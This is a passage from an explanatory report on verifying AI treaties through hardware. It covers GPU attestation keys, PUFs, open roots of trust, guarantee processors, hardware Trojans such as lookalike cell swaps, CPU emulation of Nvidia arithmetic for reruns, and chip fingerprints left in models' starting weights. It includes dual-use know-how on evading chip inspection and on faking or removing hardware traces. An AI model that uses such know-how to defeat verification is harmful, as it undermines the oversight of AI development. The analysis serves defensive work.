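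B's signature is only as reliable as B's inspection of the firmware, so B would need the source code of Nvidia's closed firmware and a way to rebuild exactly the same file from it. B would also need Nvidia's help, because the chips already in use check for Nvidia's signature. Even then, B would control only the software. A hidden circuit could override the result of the signature check, and Nvidia could still certify a false key.

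The false key has a similar remedy. Gloria Z suggests using more keys to spread trust across several parties. B could, for instance, accept a GPU only if its public key carried a second certificate from B's own authority. B's inspectors would watch A switch on its GPUs for the first time, then record and sign each chip's public key. If Nvidia later certified a key held in an ordinary computer, a report signed with that key would fail B's check because B had never signed the key. This costs little and blocks the easiest forgery, but the inspectors have to be sure that each key really comes from the chip in front of them and that nobody else has a copy.

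### Keys that no factory has to store

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that exploits accidental manufacturing differences between chips. For example, when a small memory circuit powers up, tiny differences between its transistors decide whether each cell settles at 0 or 1. Most cells settle the same way every time, so the pattern is stable for one chip but differs from chip to chip. The chip corrects the few cells that change, hashes the pattern and uses the result as its secret key.

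The factory never has to handle a PUF's key, unlike Nvidia's fused keys, so there doesn't need to be a database of keys that could be stolen or handed over to a government. The key also doesn't exist in the chip while the power is off, which makes it somewhat harder to extract.

Gloria Z writes that knowing where a key came from ultimately requires trust, unless a method like a physical unclonable function (PUF) ties the key to the chip. Even with a PUF, somebody has to vouch that the key came from a genuine GPU, because the public key the distrustful government receives looks like any other random number. If Nvidia does the vouching, it can also vouch for a false key.

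A PUF removes the worry about a stored copy of the key, and if B's inspectors record the public keys themselves, B no longer has to take Nvidia's word for them. But B still has to trust Nvidia's circuit. A rigged circuit could ignore the physical variation and compute the key from the chip's serial number and a secret known to the designer. The keys would differ from chip to chip and look random, as the output of Crypto AG's machines did, but the designer could recompute any of them. Cankaya considers PUFs a useful additional defence but does not want a treaty to rely on them alone.

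### Open designs

B could look for a rigged key generator if the design were public. OpenTitan is a public design for a root-of-trust chip. Caliptra, started by AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, is a public design for a root-of-trust block that manufacturers can build into larger data-centre chips. Anyone can read the code that engineers use to generate the circuits for both.

Gloria Z concludes that "open hardware is the way". She was pessimistic about open chip designs until she saw companies supporting them. She points out that components that protect parties from each other tend to become public goods, as encryption algorithms and the core of the Linux operating system did. By June 2026, some open designs had reached commercial products. She gives the example of the Chromebook, a laptop that runs Google's software, but using one doesn't require trusting a rival government.

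More people can also look for faults in a public design. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) recommends that rival states develop verification technology together or in the open, with large cash prizes for anyone who finds a serious flaw. It argues that even the United States and China might miss something if they worked alone or only with each other.

An open root of trust would still be a very small part of a closed GPU. Even a root of trust that works correctly will sign a false hash if the rest of the GPU sends it one. Baker and colleagues therefore list two separate tasks: developing well-tested open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper protection, and getting those designs into the leading AI chips. They add that insecure chips already in use may need replacing.

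Publishing a design also can't settle who should certify the keys. Dual EC was fully public, but nobody could tell from the design who knew its secret number. Gloria Z herself lists the root of trust among the problems with "no settled design".

### A guarantee processor beside the GPU

Petrie and Aarne propose flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a design that leaves the GPU closed and puts a small, open, trusted "guarantee processor" next to it. This processor monitors the GPU and checks its work against agreed rules, while a secure enclosure protects the hardware from tampering.

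In the most robust version, the data that the GPU exchanges with other chips passes through the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest modifying the network interface controller, the component that connects the GPU to the network. A GPU with a hidden circuit could still compute something undeclared, but it could send the results to other GPUs only through the guarantee processor, and a large training run requires GPUs to exchange a lot of data. B would then have to trust a small processor instead of the GPU. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes the same point about older chips and chips too complicated to inspect, which could do the heavy computation inside an enclosure that both sides had checked.

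For verification, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough if nobody can tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. A promise about future use needs a stronger enclosure that permanently disables the GPU if somebody breaks in, since a state that no longer cared about being caught could otherwise remove the guarantee processor and keep using the GPU. Neither kind of enclosure is a solved problem against state attackers, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the open challenges.

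The guarantee processor also has its own key, certificate and manufacturer, so B has to ask the same questions about a smaller chip. Ansari also objects that the design has a single point of failure, and that no published work has addressed how much performance is lost when all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through another processor. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with strong political support.

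FlexHEG's proposers wanted it to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for the following years. But they estimate that the process would take 3.7–7.9 years if the chip maker builds it into the GPU or its circuit board: 1–4 years to change all the leading designs, and another 2.7–3.9 years until the older chips are no longer useful for the most advanced AI. If chip makers began in January 2027, they would finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Ansari gives similar figures for metering hardware inside the chip, with 18 months to 4 years of development and 4 more years of deployment.

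Adding the hardware to existing GPUs would be faster and would need less help from Nvidia. For example, a guarantee processor might go into a spare expansion slot in the server. But the processor would be easier to separate from the GPU, and someone could tamper with the parts before they are installed. A firmware update would be faster still, but B would have to rely on the security of Nvidia's existing chips, which it doubts.

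Ansari thinks the plan may be ready too late. It is practical because a few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, but that may no longer be true by the time the plan is developed. If China ends up running most of its AI on its own chips, Nvidia's cooperation will cover only one side of an agreement.

### Signatures from the chips of both states

An agreement might also require two signatures on each record of A's work, one from an American chip and one from a Chinese chip.

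In Nvidia's current system, a second vendor makes forgery easier, because A may need to forge only one of the two reports. If chips from both vendors sign the same statement instead, A has to forge both signatures. Suppose China thinks there is a 50% chance that A can get a forged American signature and a 1% chance that it can get a forged Chinese one. If the two are independent, the chance that A can get both is 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5%. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a broader version, in which every monitoring device in a data centre could have its own root of trust and an attacker would have to deceive all of them.

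Huawei is the obvious Chinese supplier, because it makes both Ascend AI chips and general-purpose processors. In 2024 its researchers published Ascend-CC, a confidential-computing design for Ascend chips. Unlike Nvidia's confidential mode, it is meant to work without trusting the host computer. It also attests the task the chip runs, including the model, which is close to what B wants to know. But it is a research design, and the United States would have the same doubts about Huawei's certifying key that China has about Nvidia's.

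China would also need the Chinese chip to collect independent evidence of what happened in A's data centre. If A ran M on Ascend chips, it would have to load its weights into Chinese hardware. If A kept its Nvidia GPUs and used an Ascend chip only to sign the hashes they sent, the signature would be genuine but the hashes could still be false. To avoid both problems, the Ascend chip would have to monitor the network traffic itself or repeat some of the computation. China would then be relying on that observation or rerun, and the signature would only show that the result came from China's own device. A would also have the device in its building and might extract the key, so 1% may be too optimistic.

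### Does the chip match its design?

All these repairs need a chip that does what its design describes and nothing else. The earlier calculation can show how much depends on this if it also includes h, the chance that the chip contains a hidden circuit that A can use. With v now covering only falsely certified keys, and e still standing for key extraction, the formula becomes

c = 1 − (1 − v)(1 − e)(1 − h).

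If v = 0.5, e = 0.3 and h = 0.1 (purely illustrative values), and B again starts with a 20% suspicion that A is violating the agreement, a valid report lowers that suspicion only to about 15%. If B certifies the keys itself and v falls to zero, the report lowers it to about 8%. If a good enclosure also reduces e to 0.05, the suspicion falls to 3.5%. Even if v and e were both zero, it would stay at about 2.4% because of h, and better keys or seals could not reduce it further.

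A hardware Trojan is a hidden malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. Some Trojans add a circuit, which an inspector might see. Others change only the dopants, the small amounts of other elements added to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Changing a transistor's dopants can leave it permanently on or off without altering the chip's wiring or number of transistors. If somebody does this to the random number generator that makes a chip's keys, the keys may look random but have only 32 truly random bits. An attacker who knows about the change would have about 4.3 billion possibilities to try, which is easy for a computer.

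Cankaya considers such Trojans nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues are slightly less pessimistic in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). They mention microscope techniques that do show differences in dopants, but expect that imaging a whole chip well would be expensive and difficult.

The usual way to compare a chip with its design is to remove the chip's layers by grinding or etching, photograph it with an electron microscope, and match the images against the layout. X-rays can leave the chip intact, but they either show too little detail or require a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) notes that stripping and imaging even one chip is so slow and expensive that a single organisation struggles to collect enough examples to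 train detection software. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and Baker and colleagues still list automatically comparing a scanned chip with its design as an open research task.

Because imaging destroys the chip, B can examine only a random sample. Suppose A has 10,000 GPUs and has altered 100 of them. If B images 20 and always recognises an altered one, it has only about an 18% chance of finding any. It would have to destroy about 300 for a 95% chance. Gloria Z estimates that 1% of such a data centre is enough for a serious violation, so 100 altered chips could matter.

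If an attacker changes the masks, the stencils a factory uses to print chips, every chip made with them will contain the Trojan. B then needs to inspect only one chip to find it, provided B can recognise the change.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues investigated when a change to a chip cannot be recognised. Engineers assemble digital chips from a library of small ready-made circuits called standard cells. For example, an XOR cell outputs 1 if its two inputs differ, and an XNOR cell outputs 1 if they are the same. If these cells look alike under the microscope, an attacker could replace one with the other and reverse the result of a security check without adding anything to the chip.

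The researchers used electron-microscope images of four chips that Puschner and colleagues published in 2023. The chips were made with 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre processes, where a smaller number means finer structures. For each type of cell, they averaged many images to remove noise and recorded the positions of the vias, tiny vertical connections that appear as bright dots. They then compared every pair of cells that had the same width but different functions.

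In all four libraries, the researchers found pairs of cells that looked identical or nearly identical in the images. Most of these pairs were logical opposites, like XOR and XNOR, or a cell that passes a bit on and one that flips it. The 28-nanometre library was markedly worse than the others, which matters for AI chips because their structures are much finer still. The researchers concluded that the similarity comes largely from the cells themselves, so a better microscope of the same kind might not help much.

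They also used such a swap to put a working backdoor into Ibex, the open-source processor core in OpenTitan. The backdoor gave an ordinary program privileges it should not have had, and an inspection like the one in 2023 would not have shown it. So even if a root of trust's design is public, an inspector may be unable to confirm that the factory followed it.

The study's new comparison method found every cell that Puschner and colleagues had replaced in their test chips, and it raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But those replacements were largely random, and a skilled attacker would replace a cell with one that looks similar. Designers can prevent this by finding the similar pairs in advance and leaving them out, which according to Dorschel and colleagues takes very little extra space and slows the chip very little.

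That defence works only against the attacker they had in mind, who has access to the design files and swaps cells from the normal library. One employee at a factory could carry out this attack. They assumed that the company that designed the chip was honest and that the factory didn't alter the manufacturing process. They say no practical defence exists against an attacker without such limits. China would have to assume that Nvidia, the company it suspects, and a TSMC factory in Taiwan were both honest.

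B could also run the chip and look for wrong behaviour. *COVERT* (2026) uses language models to write test programs that cause rare events inside a processor, in case one of them triggers a Trojan. It is meant for commercial processors whose original design the buyer may not have, and it calls reliable checks on such chips a "critical unmet need". A test program can reveal a Trojan by triggering it, but is very unlikely to do so if the trigger is one particular long number in the input.

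B might do better to watch the chips being made. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to Petrie and Aarne's report, suggests that an international body oversee the production of guarantee processors. The factory's machines could be locked so that they make only the agreed design. Cameras would watch the production line, inspectors would image chips in detail, and outside researchers could attack randomly chosen samples. A saboteur would have to alter several machines unnoticed, direct the altered chips to the right place and get them past both the imaging and the random tests.

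Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, also recommend several layers of protection. They surveyed attacks and countermeasures from design to manufacture, and found that "no single technique provides sufficient protection". They would apply the strictest checks to the chips where a successful attack would do the most harm, and have neutral outside bodies verify them. But Gloria Z points out that if an auditor gets access to a factory, everyone else has to trust the auditor. Two rival states could each send their own inspectors, but they would have to agree on how much of TSMC's or Nvidia's trade secrets those inspectors may see.

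### Whether to pursue a chip that both rivals trust

Cankaya recommends that researchers give very low priority to general-purpose processors and AI chips that two rival states could both trust. It is difficult to prove that such a chip has no Trojan, and new chips take years, whereas he wants a system that states could install within weeks or months on the AI chips they already have. He adds that the main processor is not the only chip states would have to trust, since even a device that only reads data from an optical cable needs a complicated chip to turn light into bits. Specially protected chips exist for uses such as air-defence networks, but a state needs years and expensive facilities to secure a chip's supply chain even for its own use.

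Gloria Z thinks the security problems of trusted execution environments are numerous but fixable, and that commercial demand for privacy will pay for much of the work. Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* describes a verifiable supply chain for chips with such environments as within reach, though it says the subject needs more fundamental research.

Their disagreement is partly about timing. Cankaya is planning for an agreement that might come soon, while Gloria Z is describing a direction for the industry. They are also discussing different hardware, since OpenTitan and Caliptra are small security components and Cankaya's recommendation is about general-purpose processors and AI chips.

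Cankaya objects that nobody can prove the absence of a Trojan, but that is a higher standard of evidence than he uses in the rest of his system. There, B only needs a high enough chance of catching A to make cheating not worth the risk. By that lower standard, the overseen factory might be enough, because a saboteur would risk discovery at every step.

But deterrence works only if the saboteur is unsure of the outcome. A can buy a microscope like B's and find out which cells B can't tell apart. If A then swaps one of those cells for its lookalike, it runs almost no risk of being caught by imaging, however many chips B destroys. B would have to catch the change in the factory's files or machines, or use imaging methods that A doesn't know about. For a modern AI chip, Cankaya's scepticism therefore looks justified for now. A small guarantee processor is more promising, since its makers could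 use an older manufacturing process and leave out the cells that look alike, but nobody has shown that two rivals would accept the result.

China and the United States could each manufacture an open design such as OpenTitan in their own factories, and each would need to trust only the copy it had made. Each would also know what the other's device was supposed to do, though it could not be sure that the device did nothing else.

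## Rerunning Nvidia computations without Nvidia hardware

A rerun needs no signing key, but the state checking the work still has to trust the machine that repeats it. If China checks an American laboratory by repeating its work on other Nvidia GPUs, a hidden circuit in both sets of chips could produce the same false answer twice, and China would see a match. China could avoid this by using a different kind of chip, but different chips round numbers differently, so even an honest laboratory would fail the check. Cankaya wrote software that avoids this mismatch by reproducing the rounding of Nvidia's GPUs on ordinary CPUs.

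### One sum with two answers

Computers usually store the numbers in an AI model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. The 32-bit version keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ should give 16,777,217, but the computer has to round this, and the standard rule takes it back to 16,777,216. Adding another 1 has the same result. So

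(2²⁴ + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216,

whereas

2²⁴ + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218.

The computer follows the rules both times, and only the order of the additions differs.

Most of the work in running a language model is matrix multiplication, in which each number in the result is a sum of many products, often thousands. A GPU splits each sum into pieces, works on them in parallel and then combines the partial totals. The order of these additions can change the result. The chip determines part of the order, because Nvidia's tensor cores, the circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers, have fixed wiring. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four products that should add up to 0.002. Nvidia's A100 returned 0.0020, and its L40S returned 0. The software determines the rest of the order by choosing among many small GPU programs, called kernels, according to the size of the matrices.

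B could accept small differences, but this would leave some room to cheat. To measure that room, Cankaya reran A100 work on an H100 and checked whether a false description of the original run could be distinguished from the normal difference between the two chips. A false claim about how the laboratory had compressed the weights produced a difference about 27 times the normal one. A false claim about the batch size, the number of requests that the GPU processes together, produced a difference only 1.08 times the normal one, which is too small to notice. A could therefore process a few forbidden requests alongside the declared ones without being detected. Tolerance-based checks such as DiFR can limit such hidden work but can't rule it out.

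### What has to stay the same

Cankaya ran unmodified versions of two widely used inference programs, vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers, on rented Nvidia GPUs. He mostly used texts of about 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). He did not turn on the settings that make results repeatable but slow the programs somewhat.

With rare exceptions, repeated runs were identical in every bit as long as they used the same GPU model, software and software versions, number format for the weights, batch size, and division of work among GPUs. A100s from two hosting companies gave identical results, and so did the H100 and the newer H200. The A40 and the A100 gave different results, although both belong to Nvidia's Ampere generation, so B needs to know the exact GPU model.

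Cankaya got the same result whether a model's successive layers ran on one GPU or were divided among two or four. Updating CUDA, Nvidia's basic software for its GPUs, from version 12.8 to 12.9 also didn't change results on the A100, but going from 11.8 to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1–5%.

Batch size is harder to track than the other conditions because a busy server groups whatever requests arrive. Cankaya kept one request fixed and varied the others in its batch. The number of other requests often changed the output, but their contents never did. The only extra thing A has to record is therefore the batch size at each step of the computation, and B can rerun one request without seeing the others. If the server reads new requests and writes answers in the same step, A also has to record the lengths of the texts. A could instead use kernels that give the same result for any batch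 size, but an earlier set of such kernels slowed the work by about 20%.

An exact match doesn't always prove that A declared the right batch size. When a model was processing its input, the batch size stopped affecting the result once the text was longer than about 4,000 tokens. When it was generating an answer, neighbouring sizes such as 4 and 5 sometimes gave the same result. In its V4 models, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek uses kernels whose results don't depend on batch size, and it claims that they reduce speed very little. These kernels make a rerun simpler but remove the evidence of extra requests. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require kernels whose results reveal the batch size.

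He found only one source of true randomness, a kernel called exllama that some models use when their weights are compressed to small integers. In exllama, many parallel threads use an operation called atomicAdd to add to the same number as soon as each one finishes. The order of the additions depends on timing, so the rounding changes from run to run. The language model Qwen 3 8B gave varying results with exllama but identical results with another kernel, Marlin, on weights in the same format. Such kernels have become rare in inference, so an agreement could probably ban them with little disruption.

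### Predicting every bit on a CPU

If A records all these conditions, B can reproduce the results exactly on the same model of GPU. Cankaya's emulator, written in C and Python, reproduces them exactly on a CPU by imitating each step of the GPU's arithmetic.

On an A100, for example, a tensor core adds eight products to a running total. The emulator calculates the products exactly and shifts them to the scale of the largest number in the group. It cuts off any bits outside a 26-bit window, adds what remains as integers, and shortens the total to a 32-bit number. Then it takes the next eight products, in the same order as the GPU.

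That order depends on which kernel the GPU used, so the emulator has to identify the kernel. Nvidia publishes the source code of one collection of kernels, CUTLASS, but standard AI software mostly uses another, cuBLAS, which is closed. Cankaya used an Nvidia interface to list which kernel cuBLAS uses for each matrix size. He saw no obvious pattern, so the emulator looks up the kernel in a catalogue. Building the catalogue for one model takes minutes, and B has to do it only once for each type of GPU.

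Cankaya tested the emulator on Qwen 3 4B, a small language model with four billion weights. Each of its layers has an attention block, which relates the tokens to one another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The table shows the results for the feed-forward block and the whole model.

| GPU | With CUTLASS kernels | With cuBLAS kernels | Whole model |
|---|---|---|---|
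| A100 | Exact | Exact | Exact at 32 and 250 tokens |
| L40S | Exact | Exact | No result |
| H100 | Exact | Exact from 250 tokens, but not at 100 | No result |
| L40 | Exact | No result with the catalogue | No result |

The whole-model test on the A100 covered all 36 layers, from the input text to the scores for the next token, and produced no wrong bits. On the same chip, Cankaya compared about 71 million intermediate values from an attention block at 4,000 tokens and again found no differences. On some chips, the choice of library matters a lot. On the L40, CUTLASS and cuBLAS disagreed on about 17% of a feed-forward block's final values even at 8,000 tokens, so an emulator that assumed the wrong library would have produced mismatches that wrongly implicated an honest laboratory.

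The failure on the H100 came from nvjet, a closed family of kernels that cuBLAS sometimes uses for short texts. In one step of the calculation, 37.9% of the values differed. The differences are typically in the last digit or two, but an exact check fails on any difference. A cheat could also blame nvjet for a mismatch that had another cause. The agreement could exclude these kernels, or researchers could use tests to work out the order in which they add numbers.

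Badash and colleagues had already done similar work on tensor cores. To find out which products a tensor core adds together first, they gave one group of products large values that cancel out and made all the others tiny. If the result was the same as with zeros in place of the large values, the chip must have added up that group separately before combining it with the rest. If the chip had mixed the groups, some of the tiny values would have been lost when added to the large ones. Using rules found in this way, Hawkeye reproduced every tested multiplication of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices across three generations of Nvidia GPUs. Hawkeye doesn't cover a whole model, but matrix multiplication is the hardest part of the arithmetic to reproduce, and a second group has now shown that a CPU can do it.

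Neither project has emulated a leading AI model. Most leading models use a "mixture of experts", in which each token passes through only some parts of the model. Cankaya read the code of one such model and found no type of calculation that his emulator lacks. When run on GPUs, several other such models gave repeatable results with texts of about 120,000 tokens. Extending emulation to these models therefore seems feasible, but nobody has demonstrated it.

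Training is a bigger gap because the emulator doesn't yet cover the step that works backwards through the model to adjust its weights. B would still need GPUs to rerun a segment of a training run. Common software for the backward step also uses atomicAdd in several places, but B could insist on repeatable alternatives, which Cankaya notes that leading developers already prefer because they make training more stable.

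### Tables measured on Nvidia chips

GPUs also have special circuits for exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. Nvidia's circuits use built-in lookup tables, and their results can be off by up to two units in the last binary digit. To reproduce these results, Cankaya fed every possible 32-bit input to a real GPU and saved the outputs. The table for exponentials alone takes four gigabytes.

B therefore needs no Nvidia chip during a check, but somebody needs one beforehand. Somebody also needs one to work out the rules for the tensor cores and catalogue the kernels. A state that can't buy a new GPU because of export controls must get one some other way or rely on someone else's measurements, perhaps a rival's. B would need only one chip of each type, far fewer than a data centre holds, but it would need another for each new generation.

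Nvidia could also have rigged the chip used for the measurements. For the exponentials, B can guard against this by calculating the correct value for all 4.3 billion inputs on its own CPU and rejecting the table if any entry is off by more than two units. A rigged chip could then affect only the last digits.

Tensor cores have far too many possible inputs to list, so the emulator uses general rules based on tests. If a hidden circuit is triggered only by one particular pattern in the data, those tests would almost certainly miss it. This helps B, because when the pattern appears in A's work, A's GPU gives the false answer, the emulator gives the normal one, and B sees a mismatch. A fault that is always active would get into the rules, but it would also affect every other customer, and anyone could find it by comparing the chip's results with more precise arithmetic. B can therefore use tables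 from Nvidia chips without giving Nvidia much power over the outcome.

### The number of reruns and their cost

An emulator is much slower than a GPU, but B needs to rerun only a random sample. If 1% of A's records are false and B reruns k records, it finds at least one false record with probability 1 − 0.99^k. B needs 459 reruns for a 99% chance of finding one. If 0.1% are false, it needs 4,603.

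A can commit to a hash of a small set of numbers near the end of each computation, such as the values in the last layer for the last token, instead of storing all the intermediate values. These numbers depend on nearly everything that came before, so almost any change to the model, the input or the rounding will change the hash.

Cankaya estimates the work as two operations per token for each weight that the model uses. For a model that uses 100 billion weights per token and a record of 6,000 tokens, an average length in a study of actual usage, that makes

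2 × 10¹¹ × 6,000 = 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations.

One large AMD server processor can do at most 27 trillion operations per second. At 60% of that speed, it would need about nine hours for 459 such records. Cankaya expects emulation to multiply the work by at least ten, which would raise the time to about four days or more. He gives no measured running time, so the factor of ten is a guess.

He also works out two daily workloads. Before multiplying by ten, checking 3,200 records of average length would take three of these processors, and checking 32,000 records of 100,000 tokens each would take about 275. The 275 figure appears to leave out the 60% allowance. Including it gives about 460 processors, or 4,600 after multiplying by ten. Even that is too low, because the estimate ignores a part of the attention calculation that is not small for texts this long. Still, a government could afford several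 thousand processors, and checking fewer of the long records would reduce the number needed.

The smaller workload's sample is also flawed because it consists of 50 batches of 64 records each. If A falsifies whole batches at a time, B gets only 50 independent chances of finding one. With 0.1% of batches false, B's chance of finding one is about 5%, not the 96% that the formula gives for 3,200 separate records. B should therefore pick each record at random from the full set of records. It can do this without rerunning whole batches, since the contents of neighbouring requests don't affect the result.

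### If the checking machine is compromised

These figures assume that B's own machine is honest. Let q now stand for the chance that it is compromised, meaning that it will report a match whenever A needs one (in the inequality for deterrence, q was the probability of detection). If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that B misses all of them is

q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^k.

With p = 1% and 459 reruns, an honest machine misses the violation 1% of the time. If q is 5%, the chance of a miss rises to about 5.9%. Ten times as many reruns reduce it to 5%, and no number can reduce it further, because a compromised machine will approve every false record.

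Like c, the chance that a violator can show a valid attestation report, q depends on a single fact that B can't learn by collecting more results. Once B has done many reruns, it can replace c with q in the earlier calculation. There, with c at 0.5, a valid report lowered a 20% suspicion to about 11%. If China reruns an American laboratory's work on Nvidia GPUs and thinks there is a 10% chance that the GPUs contain a hidden circuit A can use, the same suspicion falls to 2.4%. If China instead uses CPUs of its own choice and puts q at 1%, the suspicion falls to 0.25%. These numbers are illustrative and apply only to violations that make some of the declared records false.

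The main advantage of q over c is that B can influence q. B chooses the machine, keeps it off any network and doesn't have to tell A what it bought. A knows whether it can get a report forged, but it may not know whether a backdoor in some company's CPUs will be useful, so cheating is riskier for A.

B can also repeat the emulation on CPUs from different makers. The results should agree in every bit, so if one compromised machine altered its result, B would see the mismatch. If each of three machines has a 10% chance of being compromised and these chances are independent, the chance that all three are is 0.1%. The chances won't be fully independent. For example, the machines may contain chips from the same factory, or B may have used the same compiler to prepare the emulator for all of them.

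Faking a result with a compromised CPU would also be harder than forging an attestation with a vendor's key. The CPU would have to output exactly the hash that A declared, because a random error would only produce a mismatch. B can make this difficult by keeping the declared hash off that machine and comparing the two hashes on a separate, very simple device. A could still hide the false hash in the input or the weights, along with a pattern that activates the backdoor, but it would have to do so before committing to them. The CPU would also have to recognise the pattern inside a program that its designers may never have seen. Like the 1970s processor in the warhead detector, a CPU older than the emulator is unlikely to contain a backdoor made for it.

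### Whose equipment counts as a state's own

The United States can more easily check a Chinese laboratory that uses Nvidia GPUs, because it can repeat the work on the same model of GPU, which is much faster than emulation. However, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of these GPUs, and it also makes AMD's processors. Intel makes some of its server processors in the United States. American companies don't assume that their suppliers are honest either. According to NIST's summary of a workshop on chip security, speakers from Google and Microsoft said that cloud providers must verify that their hardware is authentic and can't do it alone.

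Chinese AI chips include Huawei's Ascend, Baidu's Kunlun and those made by Cambricon, and their use is growing, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. It is hard to measure how far Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia, because developers seldom disclose their training hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found this in an audit of the 4,000 most downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. A rerun on these chips would not be independent of Nvidia, even if China owns them.

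An Ascend chip would not give an exact match if it ran an American laboratory's model in the normal way, because it rounds differently. The emulator allows China to use CPUs instead, which are easier to make domestically. Loongson, for example, designs its own processors and their instruction set. Its processors are slower than AMD's best, but speed isn't critical here. If a Chinese processor were ten times slower than the AMD one, 40 of them could rerun 459 average records in about a day.

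Even a Chinese processor may depend on foreign equipment and software. SMIC, the country's largest contract chip maker, relies on imported machines, including lithography equipment from the Dutch company ASML. Many chip designers use software from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence, and a rigged design tool could in principle add something to a chip without its designers noticing. But it would have to do this years in advance, before anyone had decided how the chip would be used. China could reduce the risk further by using older chips and simpler design tools, an option it would not have for a competitive AI chip.

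A country with no chip industry could buy one CPU designed and made in the United States and another designed and made in China, run the emulator on both, and accept a result only if both machines produce it. To deceive the country, someone would have to compromise both machines in the same way, and the two rival governments are unlikely to help each other do that.

The method is less useful for laboratories that don't use Nvidia chips. Other researchers have measured how some of AMD's AI chips add numbers, which would be a start on an emulator for those chips. Cankaya's emulator doesn't cover Huawei's Ascend, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. If a Chinese laboratory moved its work to Ascend chips, the United States would need some to measure. China would have the same problem with American laboratories that use TPUs, which Google has mostly rented out through its own cloud rather than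 sold.

### Starting weights that reveal a chip

In November 2026, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, used a much smaller rerun to work out which chips several Chinese companies had used. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* describes how DePue repeated only the step that fills a new model with random numbers before training starts. He needed only the published weights, not a signed report from Nvidia or help from the companies.

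PyTorch, the most common software for building AI models, gets these starting weights from a pseudorandom number generator called Philox. The generator begins with a number called the seed, and the GPU divides the work among many parallel threads. The number of threads depends on how many processing units the chip has. With 48 threads, the first thread fills positions 1, 49, 97 and so on, while with 40 it fills positions 1, 41, 81 and so on. The same seed therefore gives a different arrangement of numbers on a different type of chip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processing units. The Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, depending on the version.

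Training changes most of a model's starting weights, but some survive, such as any reserved for symbols that never appear in the training data. Others keep a faint statistical resemblance to their starting values. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) give separate support for this idea in *SeedPrints*. They found that random starting weights give a model small, lasting biases that can be used to identify it, though they studied identifying models, not chips.

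DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and chip layout, then tested the best ones on weights he had kept out of the search. Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group matched layouts for Blackwell chips, which American rules bar from export to China without a licence. Older models from the same companies matched Hopper layouts.

DePue also tested real chips. A Blackwell B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of weights from DeepSeek-V4-Flash bit for bit. Of the remaining rows, 16 were very similar and 8 had been partly changed by training, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values that he tested from the older DeepSeek-V3. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values, and the match disappeared when the seed was changed by one. DePue also applied the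 method to 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The results agreed with the developer "in every case", according to his report, which is quoted in Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*.

One alternative explanation is AMD's MI300X, which produces the same layout with about half of its 304 processing units switched off. DePue used finer details of the numbers to rule this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but for the other five models he could only conclude that it was very unlikely.

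The evidence that Blackwell chips generated DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting weights is strong, but it is weak evidence of which chips trained the model, because a company could create the starting weights on one chip and train on others. DePue's group wrote that its findings "do not establish where the chips were located", according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The companies may have rented the chips abroad, which Tom's Hardware believes was legal. The group estimated how many GPUs each model needed, but said it was not confident in those figures.

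As of mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on real chips. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that, according to DePue, senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had confirmed his results, but he didn't name them. His public code came with data for five sets of weights and left out two of the six models. Anyone with a B300 and the published weights could repeat the tests for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which makes the claim much easier to check than one based on a confidential source.

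A treaty verifier would also have to consider a prover that knows about the method. The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next big release* cites a Reuters report in which a senior American official expected DeepSeek to remove technical traces of American chips before releasing a model. A developer can now easily remove these traces by overwriting the unused weights or generating the starting weights on a CPU. It can also plant false traces, because the arrangement follows a public rule. For example, it could calculate the starting weights a Hopper chip would have produced and then train the model on Blackwell. The evidence is therefore most reliable for models whose training began before DePue published his method.

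## Where a rerun can take place without exposing the model

China could rerun an American laboratory's work on Chinese processors, but only if the laboratory handed over the model's weights, the inputs and the code. The main objection to independent reruns is that the laboratory will not send these to a rival. It could never get the weights back once China had copied them, whereas China might still discover a forged report later through an inspection or a whistleblower.

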